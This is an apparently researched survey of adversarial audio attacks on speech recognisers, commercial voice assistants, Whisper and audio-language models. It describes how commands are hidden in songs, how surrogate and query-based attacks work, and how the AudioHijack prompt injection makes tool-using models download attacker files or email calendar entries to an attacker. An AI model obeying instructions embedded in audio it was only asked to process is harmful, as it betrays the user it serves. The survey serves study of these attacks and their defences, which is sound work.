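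Some studies use computed measures instead of listeners to judge how noticeable an attack is. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, combined masking with real playback and scored the sound quality with a formula. According to *Imperio*, they tested the attack only in a chamber without echoes. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), smartphones recorded 100 altered utterances from a loudspeaker, and the recogniser's word error rate was 78.23%. That attack aimed to cause any error, rather than make the recogniser output a chosen sentence. As evidence that the attack was hard to hear, the paper reports a correlation of 0.97 between the frequencies in one clip before and after it, though a correlation that high does not rule out an audible hiss.

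Listening tests also vary in strictness. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) recommends a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones for any claim of inaudibility, because online studies don't control for participants' hearing or equipment. Schönherr and colleagues used a chamber and headphones in 2018, and their listeners could usually tell the altered recordings from the originals. Neither they nor Qin and colleagues report the listening volume, although their masking thresholds depend on it.

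None of these attacks was both inaudible and reliable when played in an ordinary room. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, tried to achieve both in a single search that used new simulated rooms at every step. They played the results in an office at distances of 0.5, 2 and 3 metres and asked 25 people to judge the sound. Masking made the perturbations less noticeable but increased the word error rate. The ultrasound attack of 2024 avoids this trade-off.

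Masking may not always make an attack less reliable when played in a room. Protopopov optimised one attack over more than 700 simulated rooms, and it succeeded in four of ten plays with a small amount of masking and in none without it. The improvement may instead come from the longer search, which took 11.5 hours with masking instead of one. Protopopov could not test stronger masking properly because the number of steps grew exponentially, and stopped after about two days of computing.

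## From songs to commercial assistants

Researchers cannot run the white-box attacks used against DeepSpeech, Kaldi and Lingvo directly on commercial assistants, because the assistants' models are secret. Since 2018, they have made adversarial sounds using an open recogniser and tried them on the assistants, or sent test recordings to the companies' public transcription services and used the transcripts to guide their attacks. They have usually had more success with the transcription services than with the assistants.

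### A command inside a song

Music suits an attacker because people choose to play it, and one altered song on YouTube or the radio could reach many devices. In *CommanderSong*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018) hid commands such as "Echo, open the front door" in pop, rock, rap and soft music. They created the songs using the ASpIRE model, a version of Kaldi whose parameters they fully knew.

Kaldi, a hybrid recogniser, gives each of its numbered states a probability in every frame. In a spoken "Echo", the opening vowel appears as one frame of state 6383 followed by seven frames of state 5760. The attack takes the sequence of states *b* from a recording of the command and changes the song *x* until the song produces the same sequence:

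minimise ‖*g*(*x* + *δ*) − *b*‖₁, while |*δ*| ≤ *l*

Here *g* gives the most likely state in each frame, and *l* limits the change to each sample. The program can't be minimising exactly this formula, because the state numbers are only labels and picking the most likely state gives no useful gradient. It presumably works with the probabilities instead.

Like the white-box hidden commands of 2016, the attack also shortens each speech sound, which here leaves more of the song unchanged.

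Yuan and colleagues embedded 12 commands in 26 songs to make more than 200 altered songs, each taking one to two hours to produce. Kaldi transcribed every command correctly when it received the songs as audio files. The signal-to-noise ratio was 14 to 18.6 dB, so the perturbation had at most 4% of the music's power.

The researchers knew of no commercial device that used Kaldi, so they played the songs 1.5 metres from an iPhone 6S and sent its recordings to Kaldi. To prepare the songs for playback over the air, they added random noise while searching for the perturbation, which made the perturbation much louder, at about 70% of the music's power. The success rate ranged from 60% to 96% across two commands and three loudspeakers.

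These are rates of correct words, not of complete commands. One of the commands, "Echo, ask Capital One to make a credit card payment", has ten words, so a rate of 90% could mean one wrong word in every attempt. The other command was to dial a phone number, and one wrong digit would defeat the attack.

In an online survey of 204 people, 15% noticed something abnormal in the soft songs made for use as files, and 28% did in the rock songs. An average of 65% did in the louder versions made for loudspeakers. Many of these listeners blamed the loudspeaker or thought the song sounded like a radio, and only about 2% thought the noise came from the song itself. Nobody in the survey identified any word of a command.

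Some of the songs transferred to two products from iFlytek that the researchers could not examine. "Open the door" and "good night" worked every time on both. "Airplane mode on" scored zero on one and 66% on the other, which probably means the second product recognised two of the three words. An iFlytek phone app also typed "open the door" when the researchers played the song from a YouTube video half a metre away, and when they broadcast it over FM radio. None of the songs they tried transferred to DeepSpeech.

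### Correcting a surrogate with the target's answers

The two researchers who led *CommanderSong* next tried its songs on American products. Google's transcription service recognized only fragments, such as "Hey Google" and "phone". In *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), they therefore combined the ASpIRE model with a small surrogate model trained on the target's responses.

The surrogate only needs to behave like Google's recogniser on a few commands. Copying the whole recogniser would require far too much data. The researchers generated ten commands per target with 14 synthetic voices, changed the speed and added noise. They sent these recordings to the company's transcription service, using about 1,500 queries per service, and kept the ones it transcribed correctly, in most cases with a confidence score above 0.8. Recognisers differ in which distorted recordings they can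 still understand, so the recordings they kept carry information about the target. The researchers trained the surrogate on these recordings and about seven hours of ordinary speech, which kept it from learning only the ten commands.

The attack then alternates between the two models:

1. It adjusts a song by gradient descent on the ASpIRE model, which supplies most of the sound of the command. Each step also uses the directions of earlier steps, which helps the result transfer.
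2. It continues from the same audio on the surrogate, which adapts the command to the target.
3. At intervals, it sends the current version to the transcription service and saves any that work. The intervals get shorter as more of the command's words appear in the transcript.
4. If nothing works, it returns to the ASpIRE model and repeats the process.

Amazon's service first transcribed one song as "I don't". After further work on the surrogate, the transcript became "notification" and finally the target, "clear notification".

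The researchers tested ten commands on each target in October 2019. The table compares the full method with an improved version of *CommanderSong* that used only the ASpIRE model.

| Target | ASpIRE model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|
| Google transcription, phone-call model | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Google transcription, command model | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Microsoft Bing transcription | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
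| IBM transcription | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Amazon Transcribe | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Google Assistant, over the air | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Google Home, over the air | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Microsoft Cortana, over the air | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Amazon Echo, over the air | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Both models seem necessary. When the researchers used a surrogate alone, trained with about 5,100 queries, only one of four commands worked on Google's service and none on Google Home. When they kept both models but left out the target's answers, the result was the same.

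The over-the-air tests used a generous definition of success, counting a command if at least one altered song triggered it twice in up to 30 plays. On Google Assistant, "call 911" and "turn on airplane mode" worked in 19 of 30 plays and "navigate to my home" in 18, but "open YouTube" and "set an alarm on 8 am" worked in only four. Across all the over-the-air tests, including recordings sent to IBM's service, 38 of 50 commands worked more than a third of the time. In one set of tests the loudspeaker was only 5 to 15 cm from the device, although one command worked on an Echo from two metres away.

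An attacker could also play a spoken command over a song, so Chen and colleagues compared this method with their own, *Devil's Whisper*. When they made the simple mixtures loud enough to work about as often as their own songs, 43% of listeners recognised more than half of the command on first hearing. Nobody recognised that much in the *Devil's Whisper* songs, though 66% heard noise and 16% thought somebody was talking. When the researchers lowered the command in the mixtures to match the perturbation in their own songs, seven of eight mixtures never worked.

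### Searching with the answers alone

An attacker can also work without a surrogate by repeatedly changing a recording and keeping the changes that bring the target's output closer to the command. How well this works depends on how much information the target returns.

*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) used a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with many copies of a recording, each with different random noise, and scores each copy by the probability the model gives to the attacker's word. To make the next generation, it mixes the noise from these copies, favoring those with higher scores, and adds a few random changes. The attack succeeded within 500 generations in 87% of 4,500 attempts. It changed only the lower 8 bits of each 16-bit sample, and people still heard the original word in 89% of listening trials.

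The target was a small classifier that sorts one-second recordings into a few labels such as "yes", "no", "left" and "right". Making it choose another label is much easier than making a speech recogniser write a sentence, because the attacker needs to produce only one label and can see the probability the classifier assigns to each. The researchers gave the classifier the recordings as files and did not test them over the air.

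Full recognisers require many more queries. A later attack on DeepSpeech succeeded only 35% of the time after about 300,000 queries, according to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021). The attack also needed the network's internal scores, which commercial services don't reveal. Some of these services return a confidence score, which *Devil's Whisper* used, but they could easily stop doing so.

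Zheng and colleagues developed an attack called Occam that needs only the final transcript. A transcript gives an attacker little to follow, because most small changes to a recording leave it the same. Occam avoids this problem by starting with a recording that already works, namely synthetic speech of the command. It then moves this recording towards the harmless one *x* while checking that the service still returns the target *y*. For a candidate *x*′, it minimises

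*L*(*x*′) = the distance between *x*′ and *x*, if the transcript of *x*′ is *y*; otherwise infinity

A recording can have nearly 100,000 samples, too many to search at once. Occam divides them into groups and tries random changes to one group at a time. It keeps a change if the result is closer to the harmless recording and the service still returns the command. It also varies samples more if earlier changes to them were useful.

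Occam succeeded with all ten test recordings on each of five services, from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, after 30,000 queries (10,000 for Google). The success rate is a poor measure of the attack, because the search starts from a working command and never accepts a version that fails. Five simpler attacks of the same kind also succeeded every time. Occam's advantage was a quieter perturbation. Its signal-to-noise ratio averaged 14.4 dB, compared with 6 to 9 dB for the others, so the perturbation had about 4% of the original recording's power instead of 14% to 24%.

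Sending a company 30,000 nearly identical recordings is also expensive and easy to notice. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) raises this objection to query-based attacks in general and proposes using several surrogate models to create the sound without contacting the target.

Zheng and colleagues had already tried an attack without queries, NI-Occam, which uses only the ASpIRE model. It covers a song with strong random noise, uses gradient descent to produce the command's states, and gradually removes the noise. The noise weakens the song's influence early in the search, so the result contains something closer to real speech. They expected this to transfer better than a perturbation that depends on the details of one recogniser.

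The researchers played the resulting audio about 15 cm from five assistants and allowed three attempts per command. Siri, Cortana and iFlytek's assistant each accepted six of ten commands, while Google Assistant and an Echo each accepted four. On average, about 6% of 37 volunteers recognised most of a command on first hearing, but more than a quarter could hear talking.

| Attack | What it needs from the target | Queries | Tested on |
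|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm, Alzantot and colleagues | Probability of every label | Up to 500 generations | Single-word classifier |
| *Devil's Whisper*, Chen and colleagues | Transcripts and, where available, confidence scores | About 1,500 for the surrogate | Transcription services and assistants |
| Occam, Zheng and colleagues | Transcripts | 10,000 to 30,000 | Transcription services |
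| NI-Occam, Zheng and colleagues | Nothing | None | Assistants |

Zheng and colleagues also tried to reproduce *Devil's Whisper*, and their version succeeded with 27 of 50 commands across the five services. Three services returned no confidence scores, so the surrogate had poorer training data for those. Even with the scores, only five of ten commands worked on Google and eight on Microsoft, where the original study had reported ten of ten.

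### Why perturbations rarely transfer

The survey *SoK* reports that attacks on speech recognisers almost always failed to transfer in its experiments. This differs from image recognition. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attack on image services in which a surrogate trained with 800 queries achieved over 90% transfer. Their own speech surrogate achieved 25% after 5,100 queries. The image attack used simple images of handwritten digits, which probably explains some of the difference.

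Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues identified six factors that limit how well adversarial examples transfer between speech recognition systems in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022): the type of input, the MFCC calculation, recurrent networks, the type of output, the size of the vocabulary and the length of the sequence.

Longer outputs make an attack less likely to transfer to a second model. An attack on an image classifier has to carry over only one label, while an attack on a speech recogniser has to carry over every letter in the right order. If each letter in a 20-letter command had an independent 90% chance of carrying over, the whole command would carry over only about 12% of the time. A larger vocabulary also increases the number of other outputs the second model could produce.

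MFCCs and recurrent networks make the calculation less linear, and Carlini and Wagner had already blamed this nonlinearity for the failure of single-step attacks. A perturbation may therefore depend on how one network responds to a precise waveform. A very quiet perturbation is especially likely to fail on other models, because it barely works on the model it was made for.

This may explain why the more successful attacks on commercial assistants put something like the spoken command into the music. All recognisers learn to recognise speech, so a partial imitation of a command is more likely to work on other recognisers than a pattern that exploits one network's errors, though people can also notice the imitation more easily.

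Attacks may transfer more easily between recognisers that learn in similar ways. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) and *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* found that targeted attacks transfer between self-supervised recognisers, which first learn from large amounts of speech without transcripts. An attacker who knows that a product uses such a model could build the attack on an open one, so poor transfer is not a permanent protection.

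### Siri, Bixby and the 2023 re-test

Siri was a difficult target because Apple had no public transcription service for it when researchers developed these attacks. Chen and colleagues tested Siri with songs they had made for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and seven commands worked in January 2019. By July the songs had stopped working. Simple mixtures of speech and music mostly failed too, so the researchers suspect Apple had updated Siri to ignore speech with music behind it.

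In a 2023 survey, Wang and colleagues re-tested the noise-like commands of 2016 and 2019 and made ten new *Devil's Whisper* examples. All ten worked as files on Google's and Microsoft's transcription services, but only two worked on Amazon's. None worked over the air on Siri, Bixby, Google Home, an Echo or Cortana. Examples made on DeepSpeech failed on every service and assistant tested.

The researchers suggest several reasons. Siri and Bixby had no public transcription services that could be used to train a surrogate or estimate a gradient, and companies that do offer one may limit the number of queries. The assistants may also process the sound in a way that removes the perturbation. To check whether the music was the problem, the researchers mixed an ordinary spoken command into it at the same power, and the recognisers identified the command every time.

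Commercial assistants' sensitivity to noise is another obstacle for attackers. When Wang and colleagues played white noise over the owner's genuine wake commands at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, Google's assistant still responded to 70%, Siri to 20% and Bixby to none. Making a perturbation stronger so that it still works when played aloud in a room may therefore stop the assistant from responding at all. This sensitivity also makes Siri and Bixby harder for their owners to use in noisy places.

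One attack that did work on the assistants was SMACK, which changes the rhythm and intonation of speech without adding noise. It succeeded in three of ten attempts on Siri and four of ten on Google Home. SMACK can only cause a false transcript that sounds much like the original sentence, such as "an iPhone is coming" for "typhoon is coming". Bixby corrected that example, apparently because the false transcript made less sense.

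### Tests since 2024

Yuan's more recent *EvilHarmony*, which a Shandong University publication list dates to 2025, also attacks commercial assistants. The project's web page has demonstrations on Google Assistant, a voice assistant on Microsoft's Surface Pro 9, the voice input of Doubao (a Chinese assistant) and several transcription services. Google classed the researchers' report as high impact and paid them $5,000, while Microsoft rated it low severity.

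Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing Without Noticing?*, report a 100% success rate over the air on Gemini, Alexa and Doubao, and similar results on five transcription services. They argue that people can hear a sound without paying attention to it, so an attacker should avoid noise that stands out, even if the perturbation has to be louder. Their program looks for music that masks the frequencies of the command, and dense electronic music works better than soft piano. During the search, a second term in the loss penalises abrupt peaks, which attract attention.

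An earlier attack, *KENKU* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), also succeeded every time in their over-the-air test. Its developers designed it to work without probability scores or an extra model. Occam's success rate was 77.78%, or seven in nine, so the number of commands may have been small.

The attack improved mainly in how it sounded to people. In *Hearing Without Noticing?*, 55.6% of 200 participants took the altered music for harmless audio, over 20% more than with existing methods. About 10% heard speech in it, compared with more than 43% for an earlier attack. If several people are at home, there is still a good chance that one of them would notice something odd.

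These results show that the 2023 failures do not apply to every assistant or every attack. However, neither *EvilHarmony* nor Xu and colleagues list Siri or Bixby as targets. Those two assistants responded least well to noisy speech in the 2023 tests.

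## Attacks on Whisper and on voice agents

Some commercial assistants resisted attack partly because they ignored noisy speech. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, transcribes noisy speech well after training on a large and varied set of recordings. If this training also protected it from adversarial examples, most of the older attacks would now be obsolete.

Some voice assistants now use audio-language models that can call tools such as email or web search. An attacker who misleads one of these models may get it to take an action as well as produce the wrong text.

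### Why tolerance of noise does not stop an attack

Olivier and Raj's *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) found that Whisper handles random noise and unfamiliar recordings well, but not perturbations designed to cause errors. Olivier and Raj used such perturbations to make its transcripts much worse, and also to make it transcribe sentences they had chosen. The signal-to-noise ratio was 35 to 45 dB, and at 35 dB a perturbation has about one three-thousandth of the power of the speech. The attack was white-box, meaning that it used the model's parameters, and anyone can attempt it because Whisper's parameters are public. The researchers gave Whisper the altered recordings as files.

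Training on varied recordings teaches a model to ignore most random changes to the audio. An attacker searches for the few combinations of changes that the model does not ignore, which random noise almost never contains.

Whisper also has weaknesses that older recognisers lacked, because it handles many languages and more than one task. It identifies the language before it transcribes, and Olivier and Raj easily degraded its transcripts by making it identify the wrong one. According to *Hearing the Unspoken*, a 2024 attack by Raina and Gales makes Whisper translate speech when the user has asked for a transcript.

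The failed transfers from CTC models suggest that Whisper resists attacks made for other recognisers. *Hearing the Unspoken* gives several likely reasons: Whisper's decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged sound, it was trained on labelled speech, and it takes mel-frequency features as input, while the other models took the raw waveform. But an attacker who can download Whisper can design attacks against it directly, without relying on transfer.

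### One perturbation for many recordings

Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a new search for every recording, so it could not alter live speech. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, looked for a single perturbation that an attacker could compute in advance and add to anything. They wanted a perturbation *v* that satisfies

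P( CER(*C*(*x*), *C*(*x* + *v*)) > *t* ) ≥ *δ*, while every sample of *v* stays below *ε*

Here *C*(*x*) is the transcript of a recording *x*, and CER is the character error rate, which works like word error rate but counts characters instead of words. The threshold *t* was 0.5, so an attack succeeded only if it changed the transcript by more than half its length. The value *δ* is the share of recordings on which the attack must work.

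Their program went through 5,000 recordings one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to spoil a transcript, the program searched for a small addition that would, then trimmed the total to keep it below the limit. The final perturbation was about nine seconds long. At −32 dB relative to the speech, close to the level of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, it spoiled DeepSpeech's transcripts of 89% of new recordings.

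The same perturbation caused large errors on 42% of recordings when played to a recogniser with a different design, and a slightly louder version did so on 63%. Targeted attacks on recognisers of that period rarely transferred, but Neekhara and colleagues had an easier goal, because any large error counted as a success.

The attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* adapts its perturbation in real time to what somebody is saying, which a universal perturbation cannot do. It takes the first few seconds of speech, uses a language model to predict the next words, and generates a perturbation for the following three seconds. With no delay, it raised the word error rate of Wav2Vec 2.0, a CTC recogniser, from 2% to an average of 27.9%, compared with 13.8% for a universal perturbation of the same strength.

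However, generating the perturbation takes about 0.6 seconds, so the figures without a delay are too favourable. With a half-second delay, the averages are about 19% for the predictive attack and 14% for the universal one. The quality of the predictions may not matter much, since the attack usually became weaker when the researchers replaced the predicted words with a transcript of the speech under attack.

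### A short sound that silences Whisper

Whisper's decoder writes a special marker at the end of a transcript. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) created a 0.64-second sound that makes the decoder write this marker first, so the transcript is empty. The sound is added before the speech, which remains unchanged.

To make the sound universal, they searched for the *s* that maximises

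Π_j P(first output is the end marker | *s* followed by *x*_j)

over a collection of recordings *x*_j. They made a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, from the smallest size, called tiny, to medium. They did not test the large model. Each sound silenced its model on 97.8% to 99.7% of new audiobook recordings, while a random sound of the same length had no effect.

Most of the failures involved long recordings. For the multilingual medium model, the recordings that the sound failed to silence had transcripts averaging 43 words without the sound, compared with 17 for the rest. The sound still cut those longer transcripts to an average of 25 words, mostly by making the model leave words out.

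The sounds also worked on speech quite unlike the audiobooks the researchers used to make them, with success rates above 92% on TED talks, BBC broadcasts and volunteers' recordings. They were less reliable when Whisper translated speech into English. The tiny model still produced no text at least 94% of the time, but the medium model did so for only 10.5% of French recordings and 50.7% of German ones.

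None of the sounds worked on a model of another size, with a 0% success rate in all six combinations that Raina and colleagues tested. They attribute this to the end marker having no real sound. Different models learn to represent a word such as "zoo" in similar ways because its sound is the same for all of them, but each model represents the end marker differently.

A single sound trained on the English-only tiny, base and small Whisper models together silenced tiny and base more than 98% of the time but never worked on small. An attacker therefore needs to know which size of Whisper the victim uses, or try several sounds.

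Someone could use such a sound to get hate speech past automatic moderation, or to stop a snooper's software from transcribing a private recording. Raina and colleagues call the sound imperceptible because it is short and quieter than speech, but they also expect it to resemble static, and they did not run a listening test. A program can also easily flag an empty transcript of a recording full of speech. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies attacks that suppress only part of the transcript, which would be harder to notice.

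### An attacker who controls only the recording

Much of the early work on audio-language models concerned jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a harmful answer that the model should refuse to give. Some researchers read written jailbreak prompts aloud, while others optimised a perturbation to the audio. In both cases the attacker controls the whole conversation and does not need to hide the attack from another listener.

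In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) considered indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is not the user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a meeting or identify a song from a recording that the attacker has altered. The attacker does not know what the user will ask and cannot change the request. The recording could come from an online video, a participant in a call, or a web page that an agent opens by itself.

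The AudioHijack attack makes the model begin its reply with words chosen by the attacker, such as an agreement to download a file from a given address. Like Whisper's decoder, a language model bases each new piece of text partly on what it has already written. Once the reply contains the instruction, the model tends to carry it out as if the user had asked for it.

The attack is white-box, so it needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one. Chen and colleagues consider this realistic because many developers publish their models, or versions closely related to their commercial ones. Some models also convert sound into a fixed set of audio tokens. This step works like rounding, so it has no useful gradient for gradient descent to follow. The researchers used a smooth approximation of it during the search.

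### Training across many user requests

A perturbation made for one request often fails with another, because the model's reply depends on everything in its input. AudioHijack therefore minimises the average loss over many requests:

minimise E_c[ *L*(*M*(*x̂*, *c*), *r*) ]

where *x̂* is the altered recording, *c* is a request, *M* is the model and *r* is the reply the attacker wants. This is expectation over transformation again, with requests in place of the simulated rooms that earlier researchers used. The researchers trained each sound on 100 requests and tested it on 100 others.

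The researchers also examined the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next piece of the reply. In failed attacks, the user's request received most of the attention, so they added a loss term that penalises too little attention to the altered audio.

In a test on Mistral AI's Voxtral-Mini model, sounds made for a single request caused the behaviour the attacker wanted with 18% to 65% of new requests, depending on the behaviour. Sounds made for many requests succeeded more than 77% of the time. Adding the attention term raised their success rates by at most 14 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from the variety of requests. Twenty training requests were enough for a success rate of at least 64%.

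### Disguise as reverberation

The perturbation has to be fairly strong to control a whole reply, and it tends to sound like electronic noise if it is added directly to the recording. AudioHijack instead changes the recording's echoes. It starts from the measured echo of a real room and adjusts it separately for each fifth of a second, penalizing changes that stray too far from the natural echo. The result should sound like a recording made in a slightly echoing room, which is common enough not to raise suspicion.

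For speech, the signal-to-noise ratio was 29 dB, compared with 22 dB for the better of two methods that added the perturbation directly. But Chen and colleagues measured the 29 dB figure against a version of the recording with natural echo, so it does not count the echo as noise. They used computed measures and did not test the attack on listeners. Their claim that it is imperceptible is therefore weaker than the one Qin and colleagues made for masking after testing it on listeners.

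### What the hijacked models and agents did

Chen and colleagues tested 13 openly available models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacks that did not involve tools aimed for five kinds of misbehaviour: claiming that the audio was empty, refusing the request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link, and adopting a persona such as a pirate. Average success ranged from 84% to 94%. SpeechGPT was much harder to control, with success rates of 15% to 42%. It has only 1,000 audio tokens, which gives the attacker fewer ways to change its input.

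Three of the models could call tools, and the researchers gave them web search, file download, a calendar and email. The hijacked models ran searches the attacker chose, downloaded a file from the attacker's address, and emailed the user's calendar entries to the attacker. The paper's overall success rates of 79% to 96% come from these tests on three models. The lowest rate was for the calendar theft, which required two tool calls in a row. Voxtral-Mini completed it only 59% of the time because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

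The researchers then sent altered recordings to three commercial models, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral AI. For each misbehaviour, they chose 50 recordings that had already worked on a local model.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft, Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral, Voxtral Mini | Mistral, Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming not to hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
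| Stating a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopting a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misusing a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers had open versions of the first two models. Voxtral Small uses the same audio encoder as the open Voxtral-Mini but a much larger language model, and attacks on it succeeded less often in every row.

The commercial models therefore took unauthorised actions, but under conditions that favoured the attacker. The researchers defined the tools themselves, used placeholder addresses, and sent the audio as files, rather than attacking a finished product connected to somebody's real accounts. An attacker who could not first test a recording on a local copy would also succeed less often than the rates in the table.

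The attack is less effective on long recordings. When the researchers altered 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip, in 58% of trials the smallest model responded that it could not hear the clip, compared with 97% for a one-minute clip. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised the rate to 89%.

### The defences they tried

Chen and colleagues first added a warning to the model's instructions, with an example of a normal reply and one of a hijacked reply. This lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most misbehaviours. They then asked the model to check whether its own reply matched the user's request. This check caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal replies. It was better at spotting openly malicious replies than false claims that the audio was empty, which look like an ordinary fault.

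They also tried to detect the altered audio by disturbing it and measuring how much the model's output changed. Each detector's score was how often it rated an attack as more suspicious than a normal recording; guessing would score 50%. Detectors that hid some of the audio tokens from the model scored 71% to 85%. Those that filtered or otherwise distorted the sound, a method designed for speech recognisers, scored below 60%.

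The best detector examined the model's attention weights. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. The researchers then tried to evade it by reducing the attack's effect on the model's attention. The detector's catch rate fell to 69%, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. A company could run this detector on its own model, but an outside security product without access to the attention weights could not.

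Voxtral-Mini's requests for confirmation stopped some of the emails, although they were not one of the defences being tested. Asking for confirmation doesn't depend on detecting the adversarial sound, so a better perturbation would not necessarily defeat it if the software enforces it. If asking is left to the model, an attacker could try to optimise the sound so that the model doesn't ask.

### How far this differs from classic adversarial audio

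Chen and colleagues argue that hijacking an audio-language model is a distinct problem rather than a simple extension of adversarial examples. They say that older attacks pushed a recogniser across a decision boundary, and that the attacker controlled the whole input. Their attack has to steer an open-ended reply while controlling only part of the input and keeping audible changes small.

The difference in goals seems smaller than they suggest. Carlini and Wagner's attack already had to make the recognizer output a whole sentence, letter by letter, and Whisper's decoder writes text much as a language model does. AudioHijack's loss has the same basic form as theirs, with one term for the target text and another for the size of the change. Partial control is not entirely new either, since a universal perturbation has to work on speech the attacker has never heard.

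A speech recogniser is supposed to transcribe everything it hears, including a command in the background, but an assistant summarising a meeting is supposed to treat the meeting as information and take orders only from its user. If somebody in the recording clearly says "delete all emails" and the assistant obeys, it has recognised the words correctly but wrongly treated them as an order, so better speech recognition would not fix the problem.

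AudioHijack therefore exploits an old weakness, models' sensitivity to small changes in their input, and a new one, their failure to separate information from instructions. Its search for a perturbation builds on earlier methods, and defences that make models less sensitive might help. Text-based agents share the second weakness, which calls for limits on what an agent may do.

### Transfer through shared parts

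Attacks on the newest models still transfer poorly unless the models have something in common. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) attacked video question-answering models by changing only the soundtrack. Their strongest attack turned 96% of one model's correct answers into wrong ones, but transfer to other models was limited. Even on the same model, success fell to 14% with a set of questions about musical performances. The perturbations could also be loud, because they counted distortion as low even if the original sound was only slightly stronger than the perturbation.

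The audio encoder, which turns sound into numbers for the language model, was the most vulnerable part in that study. An attack on the encoder alone changed 89% of the answers, compared with 10% for an attack that directly made the correct answer less likely. This matters because developers often reuse encoders, including Whisper's.

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, exploited this reuse. They made a universal perturbation that causes the encoder to represent any recording much like a chosen spoken command. The attacker needs the encoder's parameters but not the language model's. On Qwen2-Audio, which uses a Whisper encoder, the model returned "unlock the door" for 92.6% of recordings on average and the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" for 72.8%. Random noise within the same amplitude limit never produced the target phrase.

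Ziv and colleagues scored the model's text output and did not connect the model to a door. An attacker might be able to use the same perturbation on every product with that encoder, but Ziv and colleagues tested it on only one model.

### Surviving compression

An attack delivered as an audio file avoids the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone, but messaging apps and video sites compress the sound before the model receives it, which often removes small perturbations. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sadasivan and colleagues' 2025 attack on audio-language models failed almost completely after compression.

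Roh and colleagues made a perturbation that tends to survive compression. They used a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it, and changed these numbers instead of the waveform. While searching for the perturbation, they repeatedly compressed the result with Opus, a format common in calls and voice messages. About 88% of the perturbation's energy lay below 4,000 Hz, where Opus keeps the most detail, compared with 70% for an ordinary perturbation trained with the same compression.

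In one test, the attacker's recording sounded like a routine banking request but was meant to make Qwen2-Audio produce a sentence such as a transfer confirmation. Under moderate compression, at 128 kilobits per second, the new attack succeeded with 88% of 50 recordings in Opus and the same share in MP3, which the researchers had not used in training. The ordinary perturbation succeeded with 26% in Opus and 24% in MP3. In AAC, another widely used format, the new attack succeeded with only 2%.

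The results varied with the model and the material. Qwen2.5-Omni produced the attacker's banking sentence 66% of the time even after AAC compression. When given altered music, it falsely reported no copyright match in every trial with Opus and MP3, and in 84% of trials with AAC. The attacker's hiring recommendation appeared only about 21% of the time when the recording was a job interview in Mandarin and the model's instructions were in English.

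The perturbation had to be strong to survive compression. In the main banking test, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 5.8 dB, so the perturbation had roughly a quarter of the power of the speech. The words remained intelligible, but a person would probably notice the distortion. This matters more when the attacker needs a victim to play or upload the recording than when a caller is deceiving an automated bank agent and nobody else is listening. The attack is also white-box, and a perturbation made for one of the three models did not work on the other two.

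## Defences against altered audio, and attackers who know them

The 2016 classifier for detecting hidden commands did much worse on commands made with methods it had not been trained on. Newer defences try to detect a perturbation, remove it before transcription, or train the recogniser to ignore it. Most did very well against the attacks that existed at the time, but adaptive attacks have been harder to stop.

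### Half a recording against the whole

A recogniser usually transcribes the beginning of an ordinary sentence the same way whether or not it receives the rest. Its transcript of an adversarial example is less consistent, because the attacker tuned the perturbation for the complete recording. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) used this difference to build a detector in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*. The detector transcribes the first half of a recording separately and compares the result with the first half of the full transcript.

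DeepSpeech transcribed an ordinary recording as "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half of the audio alone as "then good bye said the raps". It transcribed an altered version of the recording as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half of that version as "he goes cancer".

The detector rated an adversarial example as more suspicious than a normal recording 93.6% of the time on Common Voice recordings and 93% of the time on audiobooks, compared with 50% for guessing. It detected every *CommanderSong* example in the test. The detector doesn't change the transcript, so it inconveniences ordinary users only when it raises a false alarm.

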